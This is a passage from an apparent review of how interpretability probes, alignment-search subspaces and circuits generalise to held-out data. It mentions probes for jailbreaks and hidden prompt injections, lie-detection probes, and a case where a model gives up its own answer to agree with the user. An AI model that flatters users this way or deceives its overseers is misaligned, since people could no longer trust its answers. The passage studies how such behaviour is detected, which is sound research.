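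To test for this, they held out one whole country at a time, so that the probe never saw where any place in it was. They did the same with states, New York boroughs and periods of time. Their measure, *proximity error*, is the share of entities whose predicted positions lie closer to the true location than the prediction for the entity itself. It is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a random one. For Llama-2-70B the averages were:

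| Data | Block held out | Error on the random split | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, year of death | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines, publication date | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

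For dates, holding out a block made little difference, perhaps because most held-out periods have training data on both sides. For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance level, and for New York it was close to chance level. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the held-out countries, the probes placed them in roughly the right direction but not the right position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They also point out that a hierarchy of yes/no features that crosses national borders could produce the same result.

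They also held out whole types of entity, such as all books or all films. The error for creative works rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the predicted dates stayed in nearly the right order. So a probe can fail on new data because its offset is wrong, even when its direction still works. A researcher who reports only one error measure will not be able to tell a wrong offset from a wrong direction.

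### What the text gives away

A place name's spelling gives clues to its location, and this shortcut still works under an entity split, just as the final "a" in women's names would. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured it by training predictors on counts of short letter sequences in the text, without a language model, using the same training split as the published probes. The predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places.

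Garg calls this score the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The gap between them is the range in which a probe can show that the model adds something to the surface text:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the ceiling set to 1, the 70B world probe recovers (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. So the model's activations contain much more information about world geography than the spelling does. For New York, the floor is 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37), and the published scores run from 0.22 for the 7B model to 0.36 for the 70B. The text may explain all of the New York scores, which agrees with the poor result on held-out boroughs.

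A text baseline is easy to run and can change how a result is interpreted. Garg compared one with published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations. The probes' accuracies ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier that used only the words of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so in Garg's view the probes' accuracies don't show whether the model represents the attributes.

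### Leaving out a dataset

Researchers often combine datasets to make the training data more varied, but a probe can then use the source of a prompt as another shortcut. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises the style of the Enron emails can label them all harmless without detecting anything about attacks. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy, or 97% when it used SAE features.

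Fomin's remedy is to *leave one dataset out*, which means training on all the datasets except one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 and the datasets' official test sets gave 0.997, but leaving one dataset out gave 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of it may be an artefact, because the pooled AUC compares scores from separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, from 94.5% to 69.1% in the worst case and from 97.9% to 96.7% in the best. Datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts also showed a gap, so single-label datasets can't be the only cause.

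Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but accuracy on left-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. None of the seven standard fixes that Fomin tried closed the gap.

Developers also need separate data for tuning probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), every test set differs in distribution from the training and validation data. For example, the harmless prompts used to check for false alarms were all about coding in the test set, while none in the validation set were. This prevents developers from choosing an alarm threshold that suits only the test distribution.

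Leaving out a dataset usually changes several things at once, which makes a failure hard to interpret. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven embedding models for language learners' proficiency, using essays from nine corpora in seven languages. Agreement with human grades, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture and 0.379 when they left out a whole corpus. That is a fall of about 35%, though the paper reports 37.9%. The probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

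Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of each corpus. Only two of the 806 Italian essays were above the intermediate level B1, and only one of the 488 essays in one English corpus was below it, so a probe could estimate the grade by recognising the corpus. But the corpora were also graded in different ways: some averaged the marks of three raters, one converted crowd-sourced rankings, and another used the level of the learner's course. If "B1" means different things in two corpora, even a perfect measure of proficiency could not fully agree with the grades in both.

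A probe that generalises may also score lower on new data because the data contain less information about the property. Garg shows this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task where one can calculate exactly how much the input reveals. On a shifted distribution, the highest achievable R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47. A probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but it recovered 82% of the available gap after the shift, compared with 78% before. A similar effect could explain part of the result on learner essays, because a single corpus covers a narrower range of levels than the mixture. The text baseline also lost about 0.11 there, roughly half as much as the probes.

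### New topics in an old template

A probe can pass a test on new topics by using a shortcut that also worked on the old ones. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a linear probe to tell a language model's lies from its honest answers, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The probe had an AUC of 1.000 in all six tests where it was trained on one subject and tested on another. But every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the game. The test varied the rows of the grid but not the columns. A harder test, which changed both the model and the way of eliciting lies, gave a mean AUC of 0.821. This suggests that the game doesn't fully explain the probe's success, but also that the perfect scores across subjects overstated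 how well it generalises.

Shi (2026) also changed the wording in *Rule vs. Consequence*. The probe had to tell whether a moral question asks about a rule ("Given the social rule that ...") or about consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved ..."). The scenarios came from four sources, and Shi left out one source at a time. Accuracy was 1.000, 0.900 and 1.000 on three of them, but 0.517 on the fourth, close to the chance level of 0.5. In the fourth source, both kinds of question began with "Given that", so the probe could not tell them apart by their opening words, the shortcut that worked on the other sources.

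Shi then wrote 32 new items with phrasings that appeared nowhere in the training data, and compared the probe with three methods that see only the text:

| Method | Accuracy on the original templates | Accuracy on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |

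On the original templates, the word counts did as well as the probe, so the probe's perfect score was no evidence that the model represents styles of moral reasoning. On rewritten text, the word counts fell to chance and the probe's accuracy fell to 0.594, or 19 of 32 items. Shi concludes that the probe goes beyond the word statistics of its templates, but the evidence is weak, because random guessing would get at least 19 right almost one time in five. The keyword list also beat the probe, which shows that the new wording still contained usable cues.

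### Probes for truth

Researchers have run more of these tests on truth probes than on most others, because a truth probe that worked everywhere could serve as a lie detector. These probes usually predict from an activation whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true. Testing a probe on a different dataset can help rule out the wording of the statements as the explanation for its score. Garg trained a word-based classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on such statements. The same classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translation, while published probes with the same training and test data reached 0.97. The wording of the number statements didn't help the classifier judge translations, so the probes must have relied on something that the model's activations add to the text.

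Negated statements are a harder test than new statements of the same kind as the training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layer 4 onwards that were trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. One possible explanation is that these layers encode whether "Paris" and "France" are associated, which matches the truth of a plain statement but is the opposite of the truth when the statement contains "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds, but the scores on plain statements didn't show this difference between layers.

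*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones about the same facts. It proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. But it counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard for a lie detector.

Studies disagree about whether truth probes transfer across wider changes of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the probes generally fail on new tasks and that their directions are mostly far apart, and concludes that there is no universal direction for truth. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists several later evaluations with weak transfer, including one where paraphrases and typos disrupted the probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found partial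 transfer. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but barely beat chance on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. In one, the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a *true* statement counts as the lie.

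The second case shows that a researcher has to define the property before choosing the test. A probe for factual truth should fail when the label means "violates what the user expects", so that failure doesn't count against the probe. The first case is a more serious failure, because the model's answer under pressure differs from the one it gave without pressure.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did well on all of them. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But no domain was held out, so the result shows that one direction can separate true from false in the domains they tried, not whether it would work on a new kind of lie. Leaving each domain out of training in turn, as Fomin did with datasets, would test that.

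### Matching the split to the shortcut

A probe for a property should work wherever the property occurs, so the shortcut must not recur in the held-out data. The cases above call for different splits:

| What the probe could rely on | A test that can miss it | A test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of each word | random split | entity split; a control task shows the risk in advance |
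| The country a place is in | entity split | holding out whole countries |
| The spelling of a name | entity split | a text baseline on the same split |
| The wording of the prompt | new topics or sources with the same template | template split with rewritten text |
| The style of a dataset | random split, official test sets | leaving one dataset out |
| Words that go together in true statements | new affirmative statements | negated statements |

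A text baseline is useful with any of these splits because it shows how much of the shortcut remains in the held-out data. If the baseline still scores well there, a good probe score is weak evidence that the probe has learned more than the shortcut.

### Generalising and being used

A probe that passes all these tests still doesn't show that the network uses the property, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own probes. To test this for truth, Ying and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, but the general direction, which predicted truth in every domain, made performance slightly worse. Nyoma's deception probe worked across model families, but adding its direction to honest runs produced incoherent text in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from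 deceptive runs never produced truthful answers.

Shi found the opposite combination in the direction for moral framing, which hardly generalised to new wording but changed the model's judgments substantially when added to the activations. The change was more than twice as large as with random directions of the same size. Those steering tests used the original templates, so they don't show that the direction has the same effect on other prompts.

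## What should a subspace found by intervention generalise to?

Swapping part of an activation and watching the output can show whether a network uses the information in that part, which a probe's accuracy cannot. But with distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers train the subspace they swap, so a high score may mean only that they found directions that push the network's output towards the right answers on the training prompts. They need to test the subspace on new names and sentences, as they would a probe. They also need to test it with new kinds of swap, since a subspace that carries the wrong variable can still produce the right output for every swap of one kind.

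### Where DAS can overfit

Suppose a researcher wants to find the part of a Llama2-7B activation that encodes a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". DAS rotates the activations at the last token of each city's name, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. It then adjusts the rotation to make the model more likely to answer "Asia".

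The result depends only on the subspace that the first k directions span, so Huang and colleagues learn just those directions and leave the rest of the rotation undefined. They store them as the rows of a matrix W and carry out the whole swap in one line:

h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

WᵀW keeps the part of an activation that lies inside the subspace, and I − WᵀW keeps the part outside it.

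The model's weights stay fixed, but the method still has a lot of freedom because W holds 512 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2.1 million, when k = 512. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and chose between them on a separate development set, where the larger sizes usually did best. A larger subspace generally changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed other attributes more. If k is 4,096, the swap replaces the whole activation and shows only that information about the city passes through that point.

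Researchers also choose where to swap. Each run of DAS covers one token position in one layer, so they repeat it across layers and often report the best result. RAVEL's main text describes testing every layer and reporting the highest score on the test data, but its appendix fixes the layer at 16 for cities and 7 for everything else. If researchers choose the layer by its test score, they are using the test data for fitting.

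A method's score in its best layer can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues used DAS to find where models store the answer to multiple-choice questions. Replacing the whole activation at the last token of the last layer always produces the source prompt's answer, because the model computes its output from that activation. On Gemma-2 2B, whole-activation replacement therefore scored 100% in its best layer, ahead of 97% for DAS. Averaged over layers, it scored 61% and DAS scored 95%. The test set also has only 50 questions. A method with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 points on 50 independent questions, so the best score among many layers is likely to be partly luck.

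Each training example is a pair of prompts, so splitting by entity means discarding many examples, as it did with the word pairs of Levy and colleagues. If 50 cities are used for training, 25 for development and 25 for testing, the researcher loses 6,250 of the 9,900 possible ordered pairs because they mix cities from different groups.

### RAVEL's two splits

RAVEL was the first benchmark to test methods of this kind separately on new entities and new templates. It covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, such as a city's timezone or a verb's past tense. For the entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assign 50% of the entities to training, 25% to development and 25% to testing, and use the same templates throughout. For the template split, they divide the templates in the same proportions and keep the entities the same. They mostly use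 prompts that the model answers correctly, and Llama2-7B averages between 94% and 97% accuracy on the selected prompts for each type of entity.

They score a subspace for an attribute, say continent, in two ways:

- *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the answer to a question about the continent to the source city's continent.
- *Iso* is the share of swaps that leave the answer to a question about another attribute, such as language, unchanged. It is an average over all the other attributes.

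The *Disentangle* score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues introduced *multi-task DAS*, which trains for both by adding prompts about the other attributes and penalising any change in their answers. Their Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, in per cent, were:

| Method of finding the part to swap | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
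|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned mask over single coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are only a modest improvement over a swap with no effect. Such a swap would leave nearly every answer correct, giving an Iso of about 95% and a Cause near 0, so its Disentangle score would be just under 50. DAS beats that by less than 10 points on either split.

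The table also seems to show that ordinary DAS does about as well on new entities as on new templates. The separate scores give a different picture. Averaging Cause and Iso over the five types of entity gives:

| Method and split | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, unseen entities | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| DAS, unseen templates | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS, unseen entities | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 |
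| Multi-task DAS, unseen templates | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

Cause, the rate at which the swap changed the intended attribute, was about 16 points lower on new entities than on new templates with both methods. Iso, the rate at which other attributes stayed the same, was higher on new entities, because a subspace that doesn't work on them also rarely changes their other attributes. Disentangle averages the two scores, so the rise in Iso offsets much of the fall in Cause, and nearly all of it for ordinary DAS. Huang and colleagues tuned the methods separately for each split, so part of the difference may come from the size of the subspace. Even so, a researcher who wants to know whether a subspace works on new entities should look at Cause first.

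The drop also varies a lot between types of entity. For cities, multi-task DAS had a Cause score of 57.1 on new cities and 55.4 on new templates, so there was no drop. The scores were 33.9 and 61.4 for physical objects, and 8.8 and 26.8 for verbs. One likely reason is that many cities share a value, such as their continent, while nearly every verb has its own past tense. The data has only six continents, so a subspace trained on Paris and Tokyo can be useful for Madrid and Osaka.

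Verbs also show how an intervention differs from a probe. A linear probe for the past tense scored 100% on new templates and 0% on new verbs, since it can't output a label it never saw in training. DAS doesn't have this limit, because it copies a value and the network then turns that value into a word. On new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense to the source verb's in 92.0% of swaps, but its Iso was only 11.9%, so it had mostly swapped the whole verb. Multi-task DAS preserved the other attributes in 88.4% of cases but changed the past tense in only 1.2%. Neither method found a part of the activation that carries only the past tense, and there may not be one. Huang and colleagues allow that a network need not store two attributes separately, and they found that no supervised method could separate a city's country from its language.

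The subspaces that multi-task DAS found in early layers failed on unseen cities. Cause was relatively high only from layer 8, and Iso rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. An early layer may represent little more than which city the prompt names, because the network has had few layers in which to look up facts about it. A map can use this to learn which continent each training city is in, but that doesn't help with a new city. In the experiment by Sutter and colleagues on an untrained network, the names also had nothing in common that a map could use. The entity split can therefore help to locate the layer at which a network has worked out an attribute, which a split that reuses the same cities could miss.

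The template split is a weaker test of the activation itself. In "Paris is in the continent of", the words that vary between templates come after the name. Because a language model processes text from left to right, those words can't change the activation at "Paris", only how later tokens use it. This may partly explain why linear probes reached at least 99% on new templates for all 23 attributes, while on new entities they ranged from 96% for continents to 0% for several attributes of verbs. Some of RAVEL's templates put text before the name, such as a worked example with another city, which makes the test harder.

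### Benchmarks since RAVEL

MIB, a later benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, applies DAS to five tasks: IOI, two sets of multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, and a part of RAVEL about cities. Its split for IOI is stricter than either of RAVEL's. Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into separate groups for training, validation, a public test and a private test, so the test prompts share no names or templates with the training prompts. Researchers never see the private test, but upload their trained map to a server that scores it.

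The algorithm that Mueller and colleagues tested on IOI has two variables: which name is the subject ("John" in the example about the store), and whether it comes first or second. It predicts by how much the model prefers the right name to the subject:

preference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the intervention leaves the signal for the subject's position unchanged and −1 if it reverses it, and "name" works the same way. The proposed algorithm therefore has its own fitted numbers. When Wang and colleagues fitted such a formula to their IOI prompts, the two main coefficients were 2.31 and 0.99.

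Mueller and colleagues searched for the two variables in four attention heads of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified. With DAS, the mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when they swapped the whole output of the best-suited heads. An error of 2.20 means that predictions ranging only from −2.7 to 2.8 are typically off by about 1.5, which is a modest result on a demanding split. Without a score for the same subspace on familiar names and templates, we can't tell how much of the error comes from overfitting. Even with that score, it would be hard to tell whether new names or new templates caused a drop, because both change together.

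For the city attributes, half of the test prompts ask about the attribute in the swapped subspace and half ask about another one. A swap with no effect would therefore get about half of them right. On Llama-3.1 8B, DAS reached 58% to 75%, averaged over layers. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. One team entered this part of it, with two variants of DAS. One variant passes the rotated activation through tanh, a function that squashes large values. The other uses a small neural network to mix the coordinates during training. These are the scores on Llama-3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets:

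| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

Both variants gained about 10 points over DAS. Citing Sutter and colleagues, Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive map might have learned the variable itself, and they ask for more controls. That explanation is less likely here because the neural network did no better than the much simpler tanh, despite its far greater capacity to memorise or compute. The network is also used only during training, so it can't be computing the attribute at test time. Repeating the test on an untrained Llama with the same split would be a more direct check.

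The private test could have shown whether methods tuned on the public data overfit that data. Mueller and colleagues report separate public and private scores for circuits, but neither they nor Arad and colleagues do so for subspaces. For the city task, MIB lists only one test set.

### What individual studies hold out

Tests on new wording predate both benchmarks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). The method learns how many coordinates to swap as well as the rotation. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of deciding whether an amount of money lies between two bounds. They found subspaces for two yes/no variables, one for each bound, and reported that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and the instructions. Changing the instructions is a template split, which matters in this task because a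 subspace could otherwise depend on the exact form of the question.

Many studies still hold out only new examples of the same kind. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both lengths to one unit and compare them, or it could compare the numbers (110 is larger than 1.2) and the units (a metre is larger than a centimetre) separately and then weigh up the two comparisons. To test for the second algorithm, each intervention swaps in the difference between the numbers from one source prompt and the difference between the units from another. They trained on 20,000 interventions and tested on 1,000 held-out ones, with half requiring a new answer, so chance is 50%.

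The main setting has only four units: millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres. A sample of 20,000 is bound to contain every pair of units unless the researcher leaves one out. The held-out interventions therefore mainly test the map on new numbers, and a map that has memorised how the model represents each unit could still pass.

Sasaki and colleagues also guard against overfitting by comparing algorithms. They gave each candidate 1,024 dimensions in total and the same amount of training data. The version with separate comparisons scored highest in every layer they report, while the version with a common unit scored above chance but consistently lower. If DAS could fit anything in this setting, all the candidates should have scored about equally well, as candidates did with the most flexible maps in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. The ranking was the same with 256, 512 and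 2,048 dimensions, with three random seeds, and in other models, unit systems and prompts.

This is good evidence that the procedure gives stable results, but weaker evidence about any one subspace. If researchers train a new subspace for each setting, they learn that DAS can find a suitable one each time, but the model could be using different directions for lengths and masses. To test whether it uses the same ones, they would have to apply the subspace trained on lengths to masses without retraining.

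### New kinds of swap

A subspace can pass tests on new names, numbers and templates and still encode the wrong variable. In two-digit addition, for example, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether the ones digits produce a carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry because 7 + 4 is 11. If the source prompt is 21 + 60 = 81, which has no carry, copying "no carry" into the first sum should change its answer to 81.

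But copying the *tens digit of the answer* from the source also gives 81. In pairs like this one, which differ mainly in the carry, swapping either variable should produce the same output. With a randomly chosen source, the outputs can differ. If the source is 42 + 29 = 71, both sums have a carry, so swapping the carry should leave the answer at 91, while swapping the tens digit would change it to 71.

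| Source prompt | Carry in the source | Predicted answer if the subspace holds the carry | Predicted answer if it holds the tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 60 = 81 | no | 81 | 81 |
| 42 + 29 = 71 | yes | 91 | 71 |

When Mueller and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B with pairs that changed the carry, DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers at the last token. They report "a total failure" with random pairs and conclude that the subspace probably represented the tens digit of the answer. Averaged over both kinds of pair and all layers, DAS scored 54%. Testing on new numbers would not have revealed the problem if the researchers had chosen every pair the same way, because the carry and the tens digit would still have changed together.

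The held-out swaps have to include cases where the proposed variable and its likely substitutes predict different outputs. This resembles testing truth probes on negated statements. For subspaces, though, the researcher has to look at the relation between the two prompts in each swap, because each prompt can be familiar even when the combination is new.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, set a stricter standard for success. He or she studied addition in several versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, using Boundless DAS on matched pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column. Swapping the learned subspace between the two sums should change only that column's digit, and a swap counted as a success only if the model then gave the complete predicted answer. Of 64 held-out pairs, one (1.6%) succeeded in an early version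 of the model and eight (12.5%) in the final one. Linear probes could decode the carry from both versions with similar accuracy.

Requiring the whole answer catches a subspace that changes the right digit but spoils the others. But the result doesn't show that the model has no variable for the carry. Dalton notes that the swaps may have been in the wrong place, the training may have gone badly, or the model may spread the carry over many components. The test is also small. With eight successes out of 64, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 23%. The score on the training pairs would help narrow down the explanation. If it was high, DAS overfitted the subspace to those pairs, and if it was low too, DAS never found a working subspace.

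Dalton also tried replacing whole activations. Dalton chose the layer and the length of text on a development set, then tested that choice on 64 separate pairs. The intervention never produced the predicted answer. Because the test pairs were separate, the selection could not inflate the final score, as can happen when a study reports the best layer on its test data.

Source prompts can also differ in how closely they resemble the base prompt. In MIB's city task, some source prompts are questions about a city's attributes, and others are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. When the source is a question, a swap can seem to work because the source's answer happens to match the predicted one. Such coincidences are less likely with the Wikipedia sentences. On Gemma-2 2B, scores for the country variable were generally lower with the Wikipedia sentences, though DAS still found a signal in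 the middle layers.

### Activations that no input produces

Every swap combines parts of two activations, and the result may be an activation that the network never computes by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. If the source is at the right-hand edge and the base is at the top, combining the source's horizontal coordinate with the base's vertical coordinate gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that, with enough swaps, this happens for almost every shape. It also reports that swapped activations from Boundless DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

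Moving an activation outside its natural range is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the direction of the change or respond only to whether a value is positive. But it can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. The paper constructs a small network with a unit that is inactive for every natural example of class A or B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of B changes the decision to A, and in one of the two cases the change comes entirely from that unit. The output matches the researcher's prediction, but no real input produces it this way.

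The side effects may appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the answer also depends on a context value. When that value is below 0.75, the network classifies the altered example as A, as predicted. Between 0.75 and 1, it chooses a third class, C, which it would not choose for any natural example at those values. If the held-out prompts all had context values below 0.75, the intervention would get a perfect score. The paper therefore recommends testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from their natural range.

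This problem is central to a dispute about DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that DAS can find a subspace that the network doesn't use but that still controls the output. The subspace combines a direction that has no effect on later layers with a *dormant* direction, one that could affect the output but doesn't vary between inputs.

In a small example, part of an activation is two numbers (x, y). On natural inputs, x is 1 or −1, depending on which name is right, and y is always 0. Later layers don't use x. They choose a name by the sign of a score, which is y plus a value of 0.5 or −0.5 from another part of the network. An intervention takes the component along the diagonal halfway between the x and y axes from a source at (1, 0) and swaps it into a base at (−1, 0). This moves the base to (0, 1), so its score rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

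In this example, the diagonal would score 100% on any held-out names and templates, because x and y behave there as they do on every other natural input. Replacing both numbers exposes the problem, because it moves the base to (1, 0), where y is still 0 and the answer stays the same. It would be strange for a variable to take effect when we swap part of these two numbers but not when we swap both. Measuring y after the diagonal swap would also expose it, since y is 1 there and 0 on every real input.

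Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that nearly everyone would accept. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first objection has some merit. Later layers rarely read exactly the direction along which a variable changes, so even a subspace that the network uses will usually include a component that doesn't affect those layers. Having such a component therefore isn't enough reason to reject a subspace. But the problem in the example remains, because the whole effect there depends on a value of y that never occurs naturally.

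Some evidence links this problem to ordinary generalisation. The paper on divergent activations used synthetic data, with ten classes arranged on a grid, to test a training loss that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a first test on held-out classes, both this loss and the usual DAS loss gave an IIA above 99%, although the usual loss left the swapped activations over four times as far from the natural ones (0.032 against 0.007). The new loss did better on a harder test, in which the classes were divided into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, with one group used for training and the other held out. Across these harder runs, the distance from natural activations in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the held-out group.

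In the language model, adding the loss with a small weight brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The paper tested transfer to a new group of classes only on the synthetic data, so we don't yet know whether the same loss would help a subspace in a language model work on new entities or templates.

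## What should a circuit generalise to?

A circuit is meant to explain how a network performs a whole task, whereas a subspace describes only one place in the network. Researchers define the task by a set of prompts, so a circuit "for addition" may be based on a few hundred sums all written the same way. Testing it on more sums in the same format is a weak check. Stronger checks change the wording, the number of items or the position of the answer, or replace the activations outside the circuit in a different way.

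### How researchers select a circuit

Automated methods treat the network as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLPs (the blocks that process each token position separately), and each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has around a million. Most methods select edges in four steps.

1. *Pair each prompt with an altered one.* For IOI, the altered prompt usually has a third name in place of the second mention of the subject.
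2. *Score every edge on every prompt.* The exact way is to give one edge the value it has on the altered prompt and measure how far m, the measure of performance, moves. This takes a separate run for each edge, so *edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from slopes.
3. *Average each edge's scores over the dataset.*
4. *Keep the edges with the highest averages*, for example the top 5%. Then ablate the rest and measure faithfulness on held-out prompts.

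For an edge from component u to component v, the EAP estimate is

score = (a′ − a) · (slope of m with respect to the input of v)

where a is the output of u on the original prompt and a′ its output on the altered one. If the output changes by (0.2, −0.1) and the slopes are (3, 4), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slopes over several points between the altered and the original input, because a slope at a single point can be misleading.

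The averaging in step 3 can hide edges that matter. An edge that scores 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half averages 0, so the method drops it. An edge that scores 1 on 5% of the prompts averages 0.05 and ranks below one that scores 0.1 on every prompt.

The same problem arises within a single prompt, because most automated methods also add up an edge's scores over token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing the usual ranking of edges with one in which positive and negative scores at different positions can't cancel. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data.

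### The usual test set

Haklay and colleagues used Greater-Than as one of their tasks. In it, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should give a number above 41. They selected circuits on 500 prompts and evaluated them on another 500, all from this one template, and used only prompts on which the model's predictions were valid. This was reasonable for their purpose of comparing two selection methods.

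However, this test holds out scattered cells from a single column of the grid. It can expose a circuit that fits only the 500 prompts used to select it, but it can't distinguish a circuit for comparing numbers from one for completing this particular sentence.

Circuits can overfit to the sample even within one template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each sample to select a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Their scoring method, which weights the slopes by how much the activation changes at each step, gave overlaps at least as high as EAP-IG's and often higher. A more stable method reduces the dependence on the sample, but the circuit may still depend on the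 template.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

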